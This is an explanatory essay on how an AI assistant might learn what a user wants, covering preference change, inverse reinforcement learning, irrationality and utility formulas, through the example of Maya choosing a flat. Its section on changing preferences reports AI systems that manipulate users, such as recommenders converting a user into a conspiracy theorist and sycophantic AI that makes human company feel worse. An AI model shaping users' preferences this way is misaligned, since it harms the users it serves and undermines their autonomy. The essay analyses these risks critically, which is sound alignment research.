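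Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, agrees that purification doesn't need an inner agent, but argues that it still fails for people whose desires are vague. Thoma gives the example of choosing between a small flat with a short commute and a large one close to nature. Someone might pick the first after an annoying journey and the second if the estate agent's office has beautiful pictures of nature on the walls. Even if rationality requires this person to settle on one stable preference, rationality and the person's other desires may not determine which one. Until they settle on one, there may be no fact about which flat is better for them by their own standards.

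This seems right, and it limits what an assistant can learn without making learning pointless. Bernheim and Rangel, whose approach Thoma thinks avoids the fallacy, would discard choices made when a person's reasoning was impaired, then rank two options only if the remaining choices between them agree across circumstances. Infante and colleagues also accept that a doctor treating an unconscious patient might need to reconcile inconsistent answers from an earlier survey to make a decision. They only object to calling the result the patient's true preferences. Maya's assistant could do the same with her trade-off between rent and commuting, as long as it asked her again before relying on the exact figure.

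### When the system changes what people want

Even someone with perfectly consistent preferences today may want something else next year. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that most alignment methods assume a single, fixed reward function. Their model gives a person a different reward function for each state of mind, and the system's actions can change that state. The designer then has to decide which of the person's reward functions to use when evaluating each action.

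In one of their examples, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially values each showing at −100 and doing nothing at 0. A single showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, after which he values each showing at 100. The total value over three steps depends on which of Bob's preferences the designer uses.

| Whose preferences count | Show conspiracy theories every time | Do nothing |
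|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob's at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 0 |

A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, because the later rewards outweigh his initial dislike. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective. Judging outcomes by Bob's final preferences is worse, because it makes converting him worthwhile even if there is only one step. Using his initial preferences protects him in this case. But if he had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would act to keep him one, and would steer him back if he began to change his mind.

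Carroll and colleagues also consider a more cautious rule, under which the system may act only if every version of Bob would consider the result at least as good as the result of doing nothing. In Bob's case, this rule never lets the system act. They compare eight rules and find that each one either encourages harmful influence in some cases or is too cautious to be much use. Their examples are invented, so they show that each rule can fail but not how often it would.

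We also can't tell from the numbers alone whether the influence is bad. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, the table stays the same, but many people would now side with the later self. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers can't avoid making moral judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

There is some evidence that ordinary use of AI changes what people want. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), nearly a thousand people talked to an AI system every day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI as a partner for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. These changes are small and could have had other causes. The differences between groups are better evidence. After adjusting for initial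 preferences, the odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high among people assigned to discuss personal matters as among those assigned to discuss other topics.

That result could reflect either influence or discovery. Some participants may have found out that they like talking to AI about personal matters, as Plott's view would suggest. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gives more reason for concern, because it found that AI systems that flatter their users can make other people less satisfying to talk to. Someone could come to prefer the AI because their friends seem worse, even if the AI has not improved. A system that counted only the user's latest preference would treat this as a success.

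Kanwal and Tran propose that designers should govern how AI systems shape people's preferences, instead of only trying to satisfy the preferences people already have. They treat a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values as separate layers that can each change as the person uses a system. They want these changes to be coherent, to rest on accurate beliefs, and to be ones the person would endorse on reflection. They also want to limit manipulation and preserve people's ability to choose when the future is uncertain.

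The proposal gives designers more to check than whether the user is satisfied, but it doesn't remove the need for the moral judgements that Carroll and colleagues describe. Bob might sincerely endorse his conversion once it had happened, though the requirement of accurate beliefs would probably rule it out. That requirement would be less useful for the piano lessons, where the child's tastes have changed rather than their beliefs.

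Maya's assistant could influence her without anyone intending it to. If it showed her only flats at 1,500 a month for several weeks, 1,200 might look cheap, and she might be willing to pay more for a short commute. She would have learned something useful about the market if rents had risen, but the assistant would have misled her if it had been filtering out cheaper listings. Her choices could look the same in both cases, so the assistant would need a record of the flats it had shown her and those it had left out to tell them apart.

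## Can an observer infer what people want from what they do?

If the assistant records which flats it has shown Maya and which ones she has picked, it can search for a reward function that would explain her picks. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns a lot of reward, while the inverse problem starts with the policy and looks for the reward function. The inverse problem has no unique solution, even for an observer who has seen everything a person does. What Maya does depends on what she wants, what she believes, and how well she acts on both, and different combinations of the three can produce the same behaviour.

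### From behaviour back to reward

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the person acts optimally and that the observer knows where each action leads. Let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a once in state s and then following the person's policy, π. The policy is optimal exactly when

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and action a.

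Each Q is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, and the observer can calculate the weights. Every inequality therefore rules out some reward functions, but many usually remain. A reward of zero for everything always remains, because it turns every inequality into 0 ≥ 0. Ng and Russell chose the remaining reward function under which the person's policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

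A machine that only has to do as well as the person may not need the right reward function. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, matched an expert's performance without necessarily recovering the expert's reward. Suppose Maya's reward is a weighted sum of features such as rent and commuting time. Her return is then

w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂,

where the w's are her weights and the μ's are the discounted totals of each feature. If the assistant's picks have the same totals as hers, they have the same return, whatever her weights are. But the assistant then does no better than Maya would have done alone, apart from saving her time.

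Most later methods apply the noisy-choice model to whole courses of action, so that one odd choice doesn't rule out an otherwise good explanation. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and colleagues used this approach in 2008 to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and got nearly 80 per cent of them right. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. But a reward function can predict routes well without being the one that drivers have.

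### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose Maya walks home from work. Turning right outside the office takes her through the park, and turning left takes her along the high street. The walk to the park is worth 2 to her, the walk to the high street is worth 1, and the rest of either route is worth 0. She turns right every day.

Multiplying all these rewards by three, or adding five to each, would not change her decision to turn right. A constant reward also fits her decision, since someone who doesn't care which way she walks might turn right.

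Potential shaping changes the rewards more drastically. The observer gives each place s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a route, each place's potential comes in once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the discount factor γ makes the two cancel exactly. If the last place has a potential of 0, only −Φ of the starting place is left, and that is the same for every route. For example, let γ be 0.9, and give the high street a potential of 10 and everywhere else 0.

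| Step | Maya's reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Turn right, to the park | 2 | 2 |
| Park to home | 0 | 0 |
| Turn left, to the high street | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |
| High street to home | 0 | 0 − 10 = −10 |

The return for turning left is 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1, just as before. With the shaped rewards, Maya would love arriving at the high street and hate leaving it, but she would still turn right every day.

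The difference matters when her surroundings change. Suppose the city builds a footbridge that lets anyone who turns left get home without passing through the high street. If Maya likes that first stretch as much as ever, turning left is still worth 1 to her and turning right 2. But an assistant using the shaped rewards would expect her to turn left, because it would count the 10 and no longer subtract anything.

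Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues (2018) showed the same kind of failure in a simulated four-legged ant. The ant learned to walk from demonstrations, and the researchers then disabled two of its legs. It failed completely if the reward it had learned was mixed up with how its original body moved. With a method that estimates the shaping term separately, it found a new way to crawl. The proof that this method recovers the right reward assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes and that rewards depend only on the state, which is rarely true of people's choices.

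Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguity that further observation can remove from ambiguity that it can't. The second kind, which they call "representational", includes rescaling, adding a constant, and the all-constant reward. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states produce the same behaviour as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in every environment, so it makes no difference which the observer uses. No experiment can rule out the constant reward either, but this does little harm. If Maya were indifferent to everything, a mistake about her wants wouldn't harm her, and otherwise the observer can prefer an explanation in which she cares about something.

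Amin and Singh call the rest "experimental" ambiguity, because watching the same person in other environments can remove it. If Maya keeps turning right after the footbridge opens, the assistant can rule out the shaped rewards. They prove that an observer who can freely choose where each action leads needs only a few such experiments. The assistant can't redesign Maya's city, but observing her in two environments can be enough. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that a person's behavior in two environments determines the reward up to a constant if the same actions lead to sufficiently different places in each.

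Noisy behaviour also narrows the possibilities, because an indifferent person would turn each way equally often. Suppose Maya follows the noisy-choice model, and the observer knows the amount of noise, her discount factor and where each action leads. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) show that shaping is then the only remaining ambiguity. One reward function that fits is the logarithm of how often she takes each action. It predicts her behaviour perfectly where she lives now, but it doesn't show whether she turns right for the park or to get home.

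Economists often choose among the possible shaped rewards by fixing the reward of one action in every situation. For example, Lee, Sudhir and Wang studied people reading serial fiction and assumed that giving up on a serial is worth 0, which seems reasonable for fiction. But if the assumed value is wrong, the model can fit the data perfectly and still make false predictions about a new environment.

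### Wants and beliefs

Everything so far assumes that Maya knows what her actions will lead to. Suppose she takes a flat an hour from her office for 1,000 a month, and turns down a similar one 20 minutes away for 1,100. Her ranking of flats A, B and C implied that avoiding each minute of commuting was worth at least 10 a month to her. But she has accepted 40 extra minutes to save 100 a month, which implies that avoiding a minute is worth at most 2.50 a month.

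She may have been wrong about how long the journey takes. If she had tried it only once, on an express train that runs only on Sundays, she might have thought it took 25 minutes. She would then have thought she was accepting five extra minutes to save 100 a month, so a minute could be worth anything up to 20 a month to her. This fits her earlier ranking.

The assistant can tell from the conflict between her choices that something is wrong, but not whether her wants or her beliefs are responsible. If this had been the first choice it saw, it would not have noticed a problem. Patience can cause similar confusion. If the distant flat had come with a free first month, she might have taken it because she doesn't mind commuting or because she gives little weight to next year.

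Rawat and Rust point out that some methods make the problem easy to overlook. "Model-free" methods of inverse reinforcement learning use records of what actually happened after each action, so nobody has to write down how the environment works. But these methods still rely on rational expectations, even if nobody states that assumption. The assistant would therefore assume that Maya knew the journey took an hour. Even professionals can have inaccurate beliefs about their own work. Anderson and colleagues inferred tennis players' beliefs from their serves and concluded that distorted beliefs explain why the players serve suboptimally.

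Cognitive scientists have tried to infer beliefs and desires together from people's actions. Baker and colleagues (2017) did this by modelling people as planners who act on beliefs that may be false. The method requires prior assumptions about which beliefs and desires are likely. Another response is to accept the uncertainty and calculate what follows from it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how far behaviour determines an agent's picture of the world, and which actions the agent might take given the pictures that remain possible. Maya's assistant could similarly conclude that if she had the Sunday train in mind, a minute is worth between 10 and 20 a month to her, and that otherwise it doesn't understand her choice.

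It could also ask her how long she thinks the journey takes. If she says an hour, false beliefs are no longer a good explanation, but she may still have made a mistake.

### Wants and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study what an observer can learn about someone who may be irrational in any way at all. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the person's reward function, and p is a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if

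p(R) = π.

The observer's task is easiest if it already knows the person's whole policy, which is what the person would do in every situation, including those that never arise. More data about the person's behavior can't help this observer, since it can already predict everything the person would do. It only has to divide the policy into a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns that reward into actions.

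Every reward function is compatible with every policy if we assume nothing about the planner, which maps reward functions to policies. To prove this for any reward function R and policy π, choose the planner that ignores its input and always produces π. Maya's decision to live an hour from work is therefore compatible with loving trains, hating them, or wanting something unrelated to them.

Three of the compatible pairs are especially simple. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate because each is just the policy rewritten as a planner and a reward. The table compares them with a sensible account of Maya and its reverse.

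| Planner | Reward | What this implies about Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces her policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Every choice is perfect, including the distant flat |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Every choice is the worst she could make |
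| Sensible: mostly gets her what she wants, with some biases | Higher for low rents and short commutes | The distant flat was a mistake |
| Sensible planner reversed | Higher for high rents and long commutes | The distant flat was a rare success |

The reversed pair works because two reversals cancel. Define −p as the planner that treats any reward function as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

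(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

So for any plausible account of what Maya wants, there is another in which she wants the opposite and is systematically terrible at getting it. Both predict the same behaviour in every situation, so no experiment on her behaviour can show which is right. This is worse than the ambiguity Amin and Singh removed by changing the environment, because they assumed the person acts optimally in every environment.

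A machine that knows nothing about the reward could try to play safe, but a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) limits how well this can work. The regret of a policy is the difference between the best possible return and the return it actually gets:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R).

Whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the worst regret that any policy could have under any reward function:

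max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

A choice between two flats shows where the half comes from. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1. The largest possible regret is 2, from picking a flat worth −1 when the other was worth 1. If the machine picks the distant flat with probability q, its expected regret is 2q when that flat is the bad one and 2(1 − q) when the other is. At least one of these is 1 or more, which is half the maximum. The machine can achieve this lower limit by tossing a coin, without watching Maya at all. The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't imply that a typical mistake would be this bad. But to work out which cases are typical, the machine would need assumptions about which reward functions are likely.

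### Does a preference for simplicity help?

Preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do, may not be enough to reject the submarine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the degenerate pairs are very simple when measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length K of the shortest computer program that produces something.

A program that contains any compatible pair can produce Maya's policy with one more short instruction, which is to apply the planner to the reward. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. But it takes only a few more instructions to turn the policy into a degenerate pair. For the indifferent planner and any other compatible pair (p, R), this gives

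K(indifferent planner, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c is small in any reasonable programming language. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations, or very close to them. In a talk about the result, Armstrong says that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational", with every decision the best we could have made. The reversed pair is also within c of the original, because it needs only two extra minus signs.

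The argument also needs the sensible pair to be more complex than the degenerate ones, which the paper only conjectures. A sensible account of a person must describe their biases in great detail. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and a full account would have to explain why this influence was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about what counts as a bias, so dividing a policy into wants and errors seems to add information that the policy didn't contain. Nobody has found a simple procedure for making this division, despite a very long search.

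These arguments show that the sensible pair is complex, but Maya's policy is complex too. The shortest way to specify everything she would do might be to describe what she wants, what she believes and how she tends to go wrong. Each degenerate pair would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, because it would have to contain that description and add something. A similar argument would count against using simplicity to find the laws of nature, since one can always put the entire history of the universe into its initial conditions and add a law that does nothing. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

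Still, the shortest program for a human being probably would not divide neatly into a planner and a reward. It might consist of a genome, some physics and a life history, and we would then have to decide which parts counted as wants. Physicists can also use a law to predict the results of new experiments, whereas Maya's compatible pairs all predict the same behavior, so watching her further could not tell us which pair is right.

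The reversed pair is a stronger objection to relying on simplicity, because it doesn't depend on how complex people are. A strict preference for simplicity might still favour the sensible pair by a few bits. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, ten bits would make the reversed pair about a thousand times less likely. But this advantage depends on the programming language. The reversed pair might be shorter in a language where minimising was the basic operation and maximising took extra instructions, so a difference in length is a poor reason to conclude that Maya dislikes long commutes.

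### How strong must the assumptions be?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone can't supply them. They call these normative assumptions, and compare the problem to David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows purely from statements about what is. They don't think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions.

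Very weak assumptions can rule out the absurd explanations. If the assistant assumes that Maya does better by her own standards than she would by choosing at random, it can discard the anti-greedy planner and the reversal of any reasonably competent planner. If it also assumes that she wants something and sometimes makes mistakes, it can discard the other two degenerate pairs. But these assumptions still allow a Maya who is indifferent on some days and perfectly rational on the others. More importantly, they don't settle the assistant's original question, because they fit both a Maya who dislikes commuting and made a mistake and one who has stopped minding trains but makes mistakes about kitchens.

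To answer that question, the assistant needs assumptions about which of her choices to trust. It might assume that she chooses better after a week's thought than on the afternoon of a viewing. If she signed for the distant flat within an hour of seeing it, that would then suggest a mistake. Her later comments could also help, for example if she says she wishes she had paid attention to the commute. But her policy includes what she says as well as what she picks, so treating her regret as evidence of a mistake is another assumption. That assumption is sensible, though people can also regret good decisions.

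If the assistant only has to choose as well as Maya does, it can copy the mix of rents and commutes she picks, including her mistakes. It has to make assumptions about her mistakes only if it is supposed to choose better than she would.

In an essay, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes what he calls the "easy goal inference problem". Suppose we have unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The problem is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls it easy because it leaves out the practical difficulties of collecting data and computing the answer, but he regards it as wide open. Machine learning usually improves a model by making it more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person would reproduce the person's mistakes. Christiano calls the model of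 these mistakes "the main affair" because it determines which parts of the behaviour a machine should keep.

Christiano thinks simple models of error work well enough in narrow domains, where people are roughly rational, such as driving from one place to another. The results from Google Maps support this. He doubts they will work for designing a city or running a company. Choosing a flat is presumably somewhere in between, since rent and commute are easy to compare, but a flat also affects friendships, sleep and whether someone gets a dog.

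Evidence from inside a person's head might reduce the need for assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who can beat her only if he holds two particular cards. This is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe his confidence means he has the cards. The two rewards are exact opposites and explain the call equally well. If we could read the procedure in Alice's head, we could check whether she based her decision on the odds or on Bob's manner. But we would first have to know which parts of the procedure represent cards, Bob and winning, and nobody has labelled a human brain in this way.

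### Models of people that are partly wrong

In practice, researchers have to choose a model of how people err. The model can include biases that psychologists have documented. Evans and colleagues, for example, infer a person's preferences together with biases such as planning only a short way ahead. If a method assumes that errors are random, a systematic bias can make its estimates badly wrong, because a person who makes the same mistake every day looks like someone who wants the result.

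A known bias can even make a person's wants easier to infer. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan and colleagues describe someone who must pass a dangerous hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. The observer can infer this preference only if it knows that the person is an optimist; otherwise it may conclude that they don't mind falling into the hole.

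The alternative is to learn the biases from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) by training a model of the person's planning along with the reward. Learning the planner gave better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But the learned planner had to be one that a computer can adjust gradually, and it planned less accurately than an exact one. This inaccuracy hurt the estimates far more than learning the bias helped them. Shah and colleagues recommend combining flexible learning with knowledge of particular human biases. Learning the biases still requires normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann note that work of this kind either keeps the planner close to noisy rationality or trains it on examples where the reward is already known.

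No model of human behaviour will be exactly right. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore ask how wrong a model can be before the reward inferred from it is wrong too. They derive exact conditions for the standard models, which assume that people are optimal or noisily optimal. The problem would be manageable if small errors in the model always led to small errors in the reward, but it might be insurmountable in practice if they could lead to large ones.

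Both can happen even in a very simple case. Suppose Maya follows the noisy-choice model, except that she clicks on the wrong flat once in every 100 choices, and the assistant doesn't know about the wrong clicks. If the true gap between two flats is one unit, she ends up with the better one 72.6 per cent of the time instead of 73.1, and the assistant estimates a gap of 0.98, an error that hardly matters. If the true gap is 20 units, she ends up with the better flat 99 per cent of the time, and the assistant estimates a gap of 4.6. The rate of wrong clicks is the same in both cases, but in the second the assistant underestimates the gap by more than three quarters. It could then accept a damp basement in exchange for a slightly shorter commute.

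According to Skalse and Abate, experiments by Chan and colleagues found that wrong models of behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but that these errors shrink as the models improve. Freedman and colleagues (2020) found that being wrong about which options a person was choosing between can be catastrophic. The assistant makes this mistake when Maya scrolls past a listing with no photograph and it assumes she has rejected the listing.

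### People who are still learning

Another common assumption is that the person already knows how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer watching someone who is still learning how. Suppose Maya has moved into the distant flat and is trying different ways to get to work. The observer sees which one she takes each day, but not how much she enjoys it.

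They first assume only that Maya is a "no-regret" learner. This means that the average amount she loses per day by not always taking the best option falls towards zero. The observer can then learn what she likes best with a very simple rule, which is to predict that today's best option is whatever she took yesterday. If her total regret after T days is at most f(T), and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total regret of someone who followed these predictions would be at most

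1 + f(T).

But the observer may learn nothing about her other preferences. If she takes the tram every day from the start, she may love the tram and hate the bus, or like them equally. She has no regret in either case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the full reward function here, however long the observer watches. The assistant could recommend the tram, but if the tram line closed, it might have no basis for suggesting an alternative.

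The observer can learn more if Maya follows the noisy-choice model and her estimates of the options converge on their true values. It can then infer the reward from how often she chooses each option, because the misleading choices she made while learning become a shrinking share of the total. If she learns at a typical rate, the observer's total error grows roughly with the square root of time, so its average error falls towards zero.

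Inferring what people want from their choices can be slow. Suppose Maya spends her first 30 working days trying the tram, the bus and her bicycle equally often. After that, she takes the tram 67 per cent of the time, the bus 24 per cent and the bicycle 9 per cent. The true gap in utility between the tram and the bicycle is 2 units. An assistant that counted all her journeys would estimate the gap at 1.7 after 300 working days, and would need about seven years to get within 0.05 of the true value. It could do better by ignoring the first 30 days, if it knew when she had stopped experimenting.

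Both results assume that people eventually settle on what is best for them, or at least on what they think is best, with correct estimates. That is plausible for a journey Maya makes every day, but less so for her choice of flat, because she may rent only a handful in her life and never try most of the alternatives.

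## Can utility be written down as a formula or a list of criteria?

Maya will rent too few flats for the assistant to learn all her preferences by watching her. The assistant could instead write down what makes a flat good for her and calculate a score for each new listing. People have tried to calculate utility this way for more than two centuries. The arithmetic is usually easy, but someone has to decide what to count, how much weight to give each item, and whether one item changes the value of another.

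### Bentham's sum

Bentham set out the best-known procedure in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. He listed seven circumstances that affect the value of a pleasure or pain.

| Circumstance | Meaning | What the calculation still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | how strong it is | a unit of strength |
| Duration | how long it lasts | a rule for combining length with strength |
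| Certainty | how likely it is | a probability |
| Propinquity | how soon it will come | a discount rate |
| Fecundity | the chance that more of the same kind will follow | a decision about how far ahead to look |
| Purity | the chance that the opposite kind won't follow | the same decision |
| Extent | how many people it affects | a way to compare people |

To judge an act, Bentham adds up the values of the immediate and later pleasures it produces for one person, then subtracts the values of the immediate and later pains. He repeats this for everyone else affected and adds up the results. Fecundity and purity don't need separate numbers because the sum already includes the later pleasures and pains. Multiplying by fecundity would count them twice.

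The procedure starts from the value of each pleasure, but Bentham never explains how to calculate that value from the circumstances. One could multiply intensity by duration, probability and a discount for delay, but he gives no unit of intensity. He noticed that buyers of land don't need one. They pay more for longer, surer or earlier possession, but ignore how intense the owner's pleasure will be, because that depends on how the owner uses the land.

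Warke (2000) reports in *A Reconstruction of Classical Utilitarianism* that Bentham admitted in 1822 that intensity was "not susceptible of precise expression", though he thought the other circumstances of a pleasure were. Bentham used the market rate of interest to discount later pleasures. Warke illustrates the problem with two friends, Geri and Ben, choosing between photography exhibitions. The first offers 12 units of visual pleasure, 6 of friendly company and 8 of discomfort at irreverent pictures. The second offers 6, 6 and 0. If every unit counts equally and discomfort is subtracted, the first exhibition scores 10 and the second 12. Geri doesn't mind irreverence, and her weights of 0.2 for visual pleasure, 0.8 for company and 0 for discomfort give the first exhibition 7.2 and the second 6. Ben's weights of 0.3, 1.2 and −0.5 give them 6.8 and 9. The better choice therefore depends on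 the weights, which Bentham had no method for finding.

He didn't expect anyone to go through the whole procedure before every moral judgement or law. But he thought people should keep it in mind, and that a judgement would be more exact the closer it came to the full calculation.

### Adding up attributes

Multi-attribute utility theory replaces Bentham's pleasures with features of an outcome that someone can look up, such as a flat's rent or commute. In its simplest form, called additive, the utility of an outcome x is

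u(x) = λ₁v₁(x₁) + λ₂v₂(x₂) + … + λₙvₙ(xₙ).

Each v scores one attribute from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, and each λ is the weight of that attribute.

The lottery method can supply the numbers that Bentham lacked. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) describes how to do this one attribute at a time. The assistant could ask Maya what chance of a 20-minute commute, with a 50-minute commute otherwise, would be as good as a certain 35-minute commute. If she says 0.6, then 35 minutes scores 0.6, whatever the rest of the flat is like. To find the weights, the assistant has to ask about whole flats, but each one differs from a standard flat in only one attribute. This helps because people struggle to consider more than five or six attributes at once.

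The additive form saves a lot of work. If flats have ten attributes with five levels each, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, possible flats. Maya would need about three years to judge them all at one every ten seconds without stopping. An additive function needs only four numbers per attribute, since the worst level always scores zero, so about forty numbers are enough to score every flat.

This works only if the attributes contribute independently. The exact condition is that Maya must be indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same chances for each attribute taken separately. She could easily break it. Suppose a study would let her work from home most days, so that a long commute would bother her much less. Her utilities might be:

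| | Study | No study |
|---|---|---|
| Short commute | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Long commute | 0.7 | 0 |

Suppose Maya can choose between two coin tosses. In the first, she gets a short commute and a study on heads, and neither on tails. In the second, she gets only the short commute on heads and only the study on tails. Both tosses give her an even chance of a short commute and an even chance of a study, so every additive function scores them equally. But Maya values the first at 0.5 and the second at 0.75, because the second guarantees she won't have to travel far every day.

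The assistant might not notice the problem if it only checked how Maya ranks the four flats, because an additive function that gives 2 points for a short commute and 1 for a study puts them in the right order. The error appears when the assistant has to trade the commute against something else, such as rent. Suppose each extra 100 of monthly rent lowers Maya's utility by 0.2. A short commute is then worth 400 a month to her without a study but only 150 with one. An additive function has to give the commute the same value in both cases. If that value were 275, the assistant would wrongly refuse to pay 300 for a short commute when she had no study, and wrongly pay 250 when she had one.

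### Allowing for interactions

The obvious fix is to score the commute and the study together. Generalised additive models do this by adding scores for groups of attributes, and the groups may overlap. If the assistant adds one table for the commute and study to its existing 40 scores, it needs 56 numbers. Adding a table for every pair of attributes would bring the total to 760, and also adding one for every group of three would bring it to 8,440. So the method keeps the total small only if someone already knows which few attributes interact.

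Overlapping groups also make the individual scores hard to interpret. Braziunas and Boutilier show in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) that utility can "flow" from one group to another through an attribute they share. Suppose one table covers commute and study, and another covers study and spare bedroom. With a short commute, the first table gives 10 points if there is a study and 5 if there isn't. We can move 5 points from the first table to the second for every entry with a study, and 5 points from the second to the first for every entry without one. Every flat keeps the same total, but the first table now gives 5 points with a study and 10 without, so someone reading it alone would think Maya disliked studies.

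Their solution is to define each score relative to a standard flat. With commute c, study s and bedroom b, and with c₀ and b₀ for the standard commute and bedroom,

u(c, s, b) = u(c, s, b₀) + u(c₀, s, b) − u(c₀, s, b₀).

Every term on the right is the utility of a possible flat, so the assistant can ask Maya about it. Most questions can be about just a few attributes, as long as the assistant holds fixed any others that share a group with them. Braziunas and Boutilier used this approach on a problem with 26 attributes and found it fast enough to choose questions while a user waited.

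The assistant may not need exact numbers either. It can ask yes-or-no questions that narrow the range of each utility, then choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss, a rule called minimax regret. Suppose Maya's answers put the utility of one flat between 0.6 and 0.7 and that of another between 0.3 and 0.9. She could lose at most 0.3 by taking the first and 0.4 by taking the second, so the assistant should choose the first. The rule limits the loss from gaps in her answers, but not from an attribute that nobody thought to include.

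CP-nets represent preferences without numbers. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, designed them for statements of the form "if this is the case, I prefer that, all else being equal". In their example, someone prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and wants white wine with the fish but red with the vegetables. People find such preferences natural to state, and a computer can find the best outcome in a number of steps that grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. It sets each attribute to its preferred value, starting with those that don't depend on any others.

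But the best flat is often unavailable, and a CP-net may then provide little help in ranking the others. Maya prefers a shorter commute and a lower rent, all else being equal, but these preferences don't rank flats A, B and C at all, because any flat with a shorter commute than another also has a higher rent. A CP-net can also rank outcomes in ways the person may not have intended. The statements about dinner imply that fish soup with red wine is better than vegetable soup with red wine, even though red wine matches the vegetable soup and not the fish soup. This happens because the preferred wine depends on the soup, which automatically gives the choice of soup priority.

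Comparing two outcomes in a CP-net can also take a very long time. One outcome beats another if a series of single changes, each an improvement, leads from the worse to the better, and that series may be extremely long. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) proves that this problem is PSPACE-complete for CP-nets in general. That puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method solves all such problems quickly. Some restricted kinds of CP-net are much easier, but they forbid circular dependence, and ordinary tastes can be circular. A diner may prefer red wine with meat and white wine with fish, but also prefer meat if the wine is red and fish if it is white. The paper shows that no CP-net without a cycle produces these preferences.

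### A utility formula in public use

Many health services use a formula called the EQ-5D to compare treatments with very different benefits. As *Contemporary EQ-5D-5L reference values for adults in Scotland* explains, patients describe their health on five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each dimension has five levels in the current version, which gives 5⁵, or 3,125, possible states of health. A "value set" converts each state into a number. Full health is 1, being dead is 0, and states that people consider worse than being dead are negative. An additive value set needs only 20 numbers, four for each dimension.

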